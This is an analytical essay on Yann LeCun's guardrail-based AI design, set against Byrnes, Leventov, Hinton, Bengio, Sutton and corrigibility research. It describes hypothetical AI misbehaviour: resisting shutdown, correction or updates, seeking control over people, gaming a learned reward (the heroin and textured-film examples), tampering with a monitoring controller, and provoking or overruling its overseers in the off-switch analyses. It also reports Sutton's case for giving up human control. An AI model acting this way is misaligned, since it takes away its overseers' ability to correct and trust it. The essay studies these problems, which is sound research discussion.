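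There are good reasons to let the weights vary. The paper suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools, for example, but a kitchen robot has to use knives, so the configurator would need to lower that weight while the robot cooks. LeCun could fix the guardrails' weights as well, which may be what he means in the slides by "Immutable objective terms". He would then need a single weight high enough to guard against danger in every task but low enough to let the robot use a knife for cooking.

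The guardrails also have no effect at the moment of action when the machine acts quickly. The paper describes two modes, which LeCun compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast thinking. Mode-2 is the planning cycle. In Mode-1, a policy module turns the perceived state directly into an action without using the world model or the cost. The machine learns these reactions by imitating plans it made earlier in Mode-2, much as a learner driver gradually stops thinking about the pedals. Mode-1 would probably produce much of the machine's behaviour, because the machine has only one world model and can plan only one complex task at a time.

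These habits should be fairly safe in familiar situations, since they come from plans the machine chose with the guardrails in place. In unfamiliar situations, they have the weakness LeCun sees in fine-tuning, because the machine has learned to behave well but does not check whether it is doing so. Engineers could add a quick safety check before each action, but this would slow the machine somewhat.

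### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how to build intelligent machines, so he isn't arguing that the planner would fail.

He begins with three of the drives LeCun suggests: hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that is penalized when its battery is low has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to recharge it. Pain gives it a reason to stop people from damaging it, and curiosity gives it a reason to escape dull work. In each case, control over people would be an instrumental goal.

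Byrnes doubts that removing those terms would solve the problem, because a machine may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. He also doubts that treating the machine well, as a good employer would, is enough. People without empathy feel hunger and pain too, he argues, but being kind to them does not make them kind in return. These are good arguments, but they show only that the machine needs guardrails, which LeCun already accepts.

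Writing a guardrail that makes the machine care about people is harder. LeCun's paper mentions terms for praise, human company and the pain of people nearby, but gives no method for building them, so Byrnes had to guess at one. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. A machine could earn nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin while they thanked it. It might also discover that films with certain odd textures fool the network into giving even better scores.

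In LeCun's paper, the intrinsic cost receives its input from the perception module or the world model, not directly from a camera, and good perception should distinguish a happy person from a film of one. This weakens the film example but not the heroin example, in which the people and their thanks are real. Relying on the perception module also creates a problem, because its way of representing the world will change if it keeps learning. The empathy term is frozen, so it could end up responding to something other than suffering.

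Human brains contain some mechanism that makes most people care about others, so a solution probably exists. Byrnes agrees, but says that nobody knows how the mechanism works. He also anticipates the defence that a vision paper is sketchy about every part of the design. He replies that anyone planning to engineer a new intelligent species can't treat its attitude to humans as one detail among many, and he would halt all other work on the design until someone had solved the problem. Halting the work seems excessive for today's experimental robots, but the problem will get worse as the rest of the design improves, because a better planner is better at finding flaws in its cost function.

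LeCun's list of unsolved problems in the Harvard slides overlaps with Byrnes's. LeCun includes learning cost modules and "Preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space", where the world model is inaccurate. One way to learn a cost is to watch people and infer what they are trying to achieve. But in the 2022 paper, a cost learned this way goes into the trainable critic, so engineers would have to freeze it before it could serve as a guardrail.

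In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov proposed some repairs to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's design. An "Altruism Controller" would track how much each plan was driven by concern for people and how much by things like power and resources. If power and resources drove a day's plan much more than usual, the controller would make the machine reconsider it. This could catch some bad plans without a perfect definition of kindness. Leventov admits that the controller could fail or that the machine could tamper with it, but he notes that rival approaches, including those used for LLMs, offer no proof of safety either.

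Leventov also suggests extra critic modules that would judge plans by the standards of ethics, science and other disciplines, though he conceded that this was "much easier said than done". A commenter replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered.

His later proposal, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training on the outputs of an LLM-based “exemplary actor”*, would train the planner on the behaviour of an LLM-based agent that already had good values. This may be more practical, but it requires someone to make an LLM safe first, which LeCun's design was supposed to make unnecessary. They could then use the LLM-based agent directly instead of training the planner on it.

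### What people have built so far

AMI Labs has not yet built a machine that could settle the argument. The company raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina) and bases its world models on JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). A JEPA model predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's world-model work, said it was in a "research and building phase" but did not discuss product plans (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

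The planner itself works on simple tasks. Meta's model V-JEPA 2 learned from a large collection of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They showed it a picture of the goal, and it searched for movements whose predicted result looked most like the picture. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the model always moved the arm to its target. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When the task was to pick up an object and place it, the model succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box, while a rival model that had learned by imitating demonstrations succeeded in only 15% and 10%, respectively. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each action.

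The only cost in these experiments was distance from the goal, so they did not test guardrails. The researchers set a hard limit of about 13 centimetres on each movement, but this was because the model's training data included few larger ones. The results also show that a learned cost can be inaccurate. In one test, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres, when the correct movement was about 10. The arm could make up the difference on its next move, but an error in a guardrail may not be correctable, because some harms are irreversible.

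Long plans are harder still because errors build up as the model feeds each prediction into the next. LeCun attributed the same problem to LLMs. For the pick-and-place tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

The closest test of the drawbacks of guardrails is *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026), which used LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model that LeCun helped develop, to park simulated vehicles. With the model alone, the vehicles reached nearly every goal about a metre away but at most 21% of goals four metres away, although the routes also differed in other ways. The researchers then tried two ways of making a planner safe in full parking tasks.

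The first resembles LeCun's formula. A neural network estimated the vehicle's clearance from obstacles, and any plan with a negative estimate received a large penalty. The second was a hard limit called a shield. It predicted the vehicle's path and added a margin for error, which was based on 1,000 recorded drives and designed to contain the true path at least 95% of the time. It accepted part of a plan only if the vehicle could still brake safely afterwards. Otherwise it fell back on the last plan that had passed.

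| Simulated task | Parked, with penalty | Unsafe, with penalty | Parked, with shield | Unsafe, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor-trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the shield over penalties, because the shielded planner also had better information about the vehicle's motion and surroundings. But when Kim and colleagues removed only the shield, the tractor-trailer was unsafe in 34.4% of trials. When they kept the shield but removed the margin for error, some trials were unsafe again. No violations in 288 trials is a strong result, although a true failure rate of 1% could still produce it.

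This is encouraging for LeCun's broader idea, since the shield made the vehicles safer and also helped them park, but discouraging for the version in his formulas, where safety is one more cost in the sum. The shield's guarantee covers errors in predicting the vehicle's motion but not mistakes about where the obstacles are, and it assumes that the obstacles stay still. Collisions are also unusually easy to define, because engineers can describe them with geometry. No published experiment appears to have tested a guardrail against something like manipulating people, for which nobody has a comparable definition.

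## Who should be in charge: LeCun compared with Hinton, Bengio, Sutton and corrigibility researchers

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should give their models "maternal instincts". He expects any clever agent to seek survival and control, and he doubts that people can stay dominant. The only example he knows of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent is a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, 2025). He added that most AIs with this instinct would not want to lose it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

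LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. His version has two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules. One such rule, given in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, is that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

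Both men think that engineers have to build in care for people, because intelligence won't produce it. Byrnes's objection that nobody knows how to write such a drive therefore applies to both. LeCun pointed out that parents evolved such a drive, and that as a side effect people protect helpless animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. But the drive doesn't always protect those animals, since people who find lambs cute still eat them.

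LeCun and Hinton disagree about who gives the orders. Hinton compares people to a baby and AI to its mother. A baby can get its mother's attention by crying, but she decides what to do about it, and she will take a knife away even if the baby protests. Hinton accepts that AI would have this authority. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". A columnist for TechCentral.ie criticised this line as sexist for assuming that care is feminine.

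LeCun lists submission and empathy together, but they can conflict. If a patient with pneumonia asks a hospital robot for cigarettes, submission is a reason to fetch them, but empathy is a reason to refuse. Empathy is also a reason for the robot to resist being switched off if it expects its patients to suffer without it. LeCun would therefore have to rank submission higher, at least for shutdown, but such a machine might also obey a cruel owner. Hinton's machine might refuse the cruel owner, but if its idea of care were mistaken, it would protect that idea as firmly as a good one, and nobody could dismiss the machine.

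LeCun and Hinton thus differ over who has authority, what secures it and whether it should last. The table adds the answers of Bengio, Richard Sutton and researchers who work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Sutton won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and error.

| | Who has authority | What secures it | Should human authority last? |
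|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | People | Hard-wired guardrails, including submission | Yes |
| Hinton | The machine, for people's benefit | An instinct to care | He doubts that it can |
| Bengio | People | AI without goals, which also checks other AI | Yes |
| Sutton | No single party | Cooperation | No |
| Corrigibility researchers | People | A machine with no reason to resist correction | Yes, at least until people can trust its goals |

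### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio would keep people in charge by building AI that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which explains its observations and estimates how likely things are. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

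LeCun's planner has a world model too, but Bengio and colleagues leave out the cost and the actor because they think the danger comes from goals. Besides instrumental goals, they worry about goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. They also worry that an agent could seize control of the mechanism that rewards it and then defend that mechanism against people.

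LeCun's design partly addresses both worries. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, so the machine does not have to learn its basic goals. The planner would also use its current cost to score any plan to rewrite that cost, so it would gain little from the rewrite. But it could still find ways to fool the learned detectors the cost relies on.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail on other machines. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit people had set. It would base its estimate on many theories, weighted by their probability, instead of only the most likely one. Suppose one theory has a 95% chance of being right and implies a 0.01% risk of harm, while a rival theory has a 5% chance of being right and implies a 20% risk. The weighted average is about 1%. If the limit is 0.1%, Scientist AI would block the action,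 while a checker that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

Even a forecaster with no goals can influence events. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system make predictions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, as with LeCun's guardrails. A company could also easily turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Bengio and colleagues expect some people to build agents whatever the risks, which is one reason they propose the guardrail.

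They also predict that Scientist AI will become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and a larger system should get closer to it. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Sutton's case for letting go

Sutton doubts that people should control the goals of powerful AI. At a 2023 conference, he called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones and asked who should have the authority to define them, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He argued that people with different goals live together, and that people and AI could do the same. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which would not be free to have their own goals.

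Sutton applies the same principle to politics. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he writes that with both people and AI "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety and seek decentralized cooperation". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he considers such cooperation more robust than a common purpose.

Sutton also thinks that AI will eventually succeed humanity. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in September 2025:

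1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented people. He encourages people to think of the machines as offspring and be proud of them.

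LeCun's staff comparison amounts to a reply to the last step of Sutton's argument, and he is right that power does not always go to the most intelligent. But his alternative requires developers everywhere to build submission into their AI, and the first step of Sutton's argument is that nobody can make them do so. LeCun is less definite about how long human authority will last. He told Manyika that AI will be a tool "for a long time", which could mean that human authority ends one day, but he also told him that directing AI is "a role we'll preserve".

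Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human too, so regarding AI as part of humanity does not guarantee that it will behave well. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but said that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because a change is hardly voluntary if people cannot refuse it.

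His hope for cooperation has another weakness. Bengio and colleagues argue that negotiation relies on a balance of power. People with different goals get along partly because few of them are strong enough to ignore everyone else, but a superintelligent machine might be that strong.

Sutton and LeCun both oppose efforts to slow AI down. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes Sutton as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He likened such control to speech restrictions and tariffs, according to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI*. LeCun argued against a six-month pause in a 2023 discussion with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In his Harvard slides, LeCun warned that without open-source AI, a few companies on the US West Coast or in China would control our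 culture. He wants many developers to build AI, but he wants the machines to be obedient, whereas Sutton would give them freedom too.

Their fear of concentrated power is reasonable, but it does not answer Bengio's case for caution. Bengio and colleagues argue that when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should assess the risk before taking it. LeCun replies that small mistakes in making AI safe may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*), a claim Bengio disputes.

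### Why obedience is hard to specify

Like LeCun, corrigibility researchers want machines to stay under human authority, and neither he nor they expect making AI safe to be easy. The researchers have a more basic concern, which is that they do not know how to write down an objective that makes a machine accept correction.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down and does not deceive or manipulate them. It should also keep its safety mechanisms working, or at least report a fault, and make sure any machine it builds behaves the same way.

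Soares and colleagues examined compensating the machine for being switched off. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutdown, so it has a reason to resist. If the designer offers 15 for shutdown, the machine has a reason to provoke people into pressing the button. At exactly 10, it has neither incentive, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the machine's reward by 0.01, it will leave the button broken. Nor does it have a reason to make its helpers obey the button. Soares and colleagues found no method that met all their requirements.

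LeCun's submission guardrail would face similar difficulties. If it penalised the machine for disobeying orders, the machine could reduce its penalties by avoiding the people who give those orders or by influencing what they ask for.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell tried a different idea, which was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20, and the person knows which:

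- Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person stops the action if it is bad.

The machine therefore gains 6 by leaving the person in charge. If it were certain of the action's value, it would gain nothing.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting if e is below about 46%. But suppose the machine learns more and becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the machine does better by overruling anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. In this model, the machine has less reason to defer to people as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced.

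LeCun's planner has a fixed cost function, so it has no uncertainty about its objective. It might ask a person whether a corridor is blocked, but it would not treat an order to stop as evidence that its objective is wrong. In the 2019 debate, Bengio told LeCun that he liked Russell's use of uncertainty, because an uncertain machine should avoid actions that might hurt people.

A more recent result is closer to LeCun's formula. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives a machine separate scores for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. He weights the scores so far apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that such a machine defers to people in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees the whole situation. If the machine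 learns the scores with small errors, the chance that it breaks a safety rule over many steps stays bounded.

This supports LeCun's belief that a weighted sum can secure obedience, provided engineers can make the scores accurate enough. But Nayebi proves that once an attacker can modify the machine, no general method can determine whether it will ever break the rules.

### Who can change the objective

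In 2019, LeCun said engineers could fix a bad objective by modifying it directly. But his 2022 paper does not allow "external modifications" to the intrinsic cost. Taken literally, that rules out his 2019 remedy.

The most charitable explanation is that LeCun was referring to different kinds of change. A lock could stop the machine, its users and hackers from altering the cost, while the manufacturer could still install an authorised update, as carmakers do with braking software. Handlers would make everyday corrections through the trainable part of the objective, which LeCun had called for in 2019. In 2022 he also warned that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the safety guardrails hard to control, so he probably wanted changes to be rare and deliberate.

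This resolves the contradiction, but the trainable part can correct only some mistakes. The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so if engineers leave a harm out of that cost, the critic's predictions will normally leave it out too. Handlers could teach the machine an extra cost by demonstration, but removing a bad guardrail would require the manufacturer.

The machine might also resist an authorised update, much as Russell's coffee robot might resist shutdown. The submission guardrail would have to cover changes to the objective, including changes to the guardrail itself.

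Open-source AI makes it harder to say who is in control. In his slides, LeCun calls for open platforms with shared guardrails, and different groups would fine-tune these platforms to suit their interests. But anyone with a full copy of a system could remove its guardrails. LeCun's answer is that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down evil AI. Making machines "subservient to humans" therefore leaves open which humans they should obey when people disagree.

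### The ethics of willing servants

LeCun's 2022 paper predicts that such agents will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Pain and pleasure would come from the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation from the critic's predictions. He declined to speculate about whether the design could be conscious. If it could, engineers would be creating beings with feelings and giving them the "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate" that he described in a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*. Critics of the post objected that people had used similar ideas about hard-wired hierarchy to justify dehumanizing others.

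The philosopher Steve Petersen defends the creation of willing servants in *Designing People to Serve* (2012). He argues that slavery forces people to act against their own wishes, but a robot that truly wants to do laundry gets what it wants by doing it. Its makers did not override an earlier desire, because the robot had none. The robot did not choose its desires, but humans do not choose their basic desires either.

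Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They argue that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a human, its designers should enable it to appreciate its own worth and explore values other than theirs. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing such an AI to serve would violate its autonomy even if it served willingly.

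Petersen is right that it is hard to identify a wish the makers have frustrated. But most people would object to parents who engineered a child to love scrubbing their floors, even if the child was happy. The child's consent would count for little because the parents had manufactured it.

It is also hard to tell from LeCun's design whether a machine would be happy. He treats a high cost as something like pain and a negative cost as something like pleasure. If engineers subtracted 100 from the cost of every state, the planner would make the same choices between plans of equal length, yet by his labels the machine's pain could become pleasure. It seems unlikely that welfare depends on such an arbitrary number, so the machine's owners couldn't tell from its cost or its behaviour whether it was suffering.

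Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and he can avoid doing so because he is willing to give up control of them. For LeCun and the corrigibility researchers, this moral objection conflicts with safety, since a machine free to reject its makers' values might also refuse to be shut down. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend not building machines whose moral status is unclear. Bengio's machine without goals may fit that advice better than LeCun's, which would have drives resembling hunger, pain and a desire for human company.
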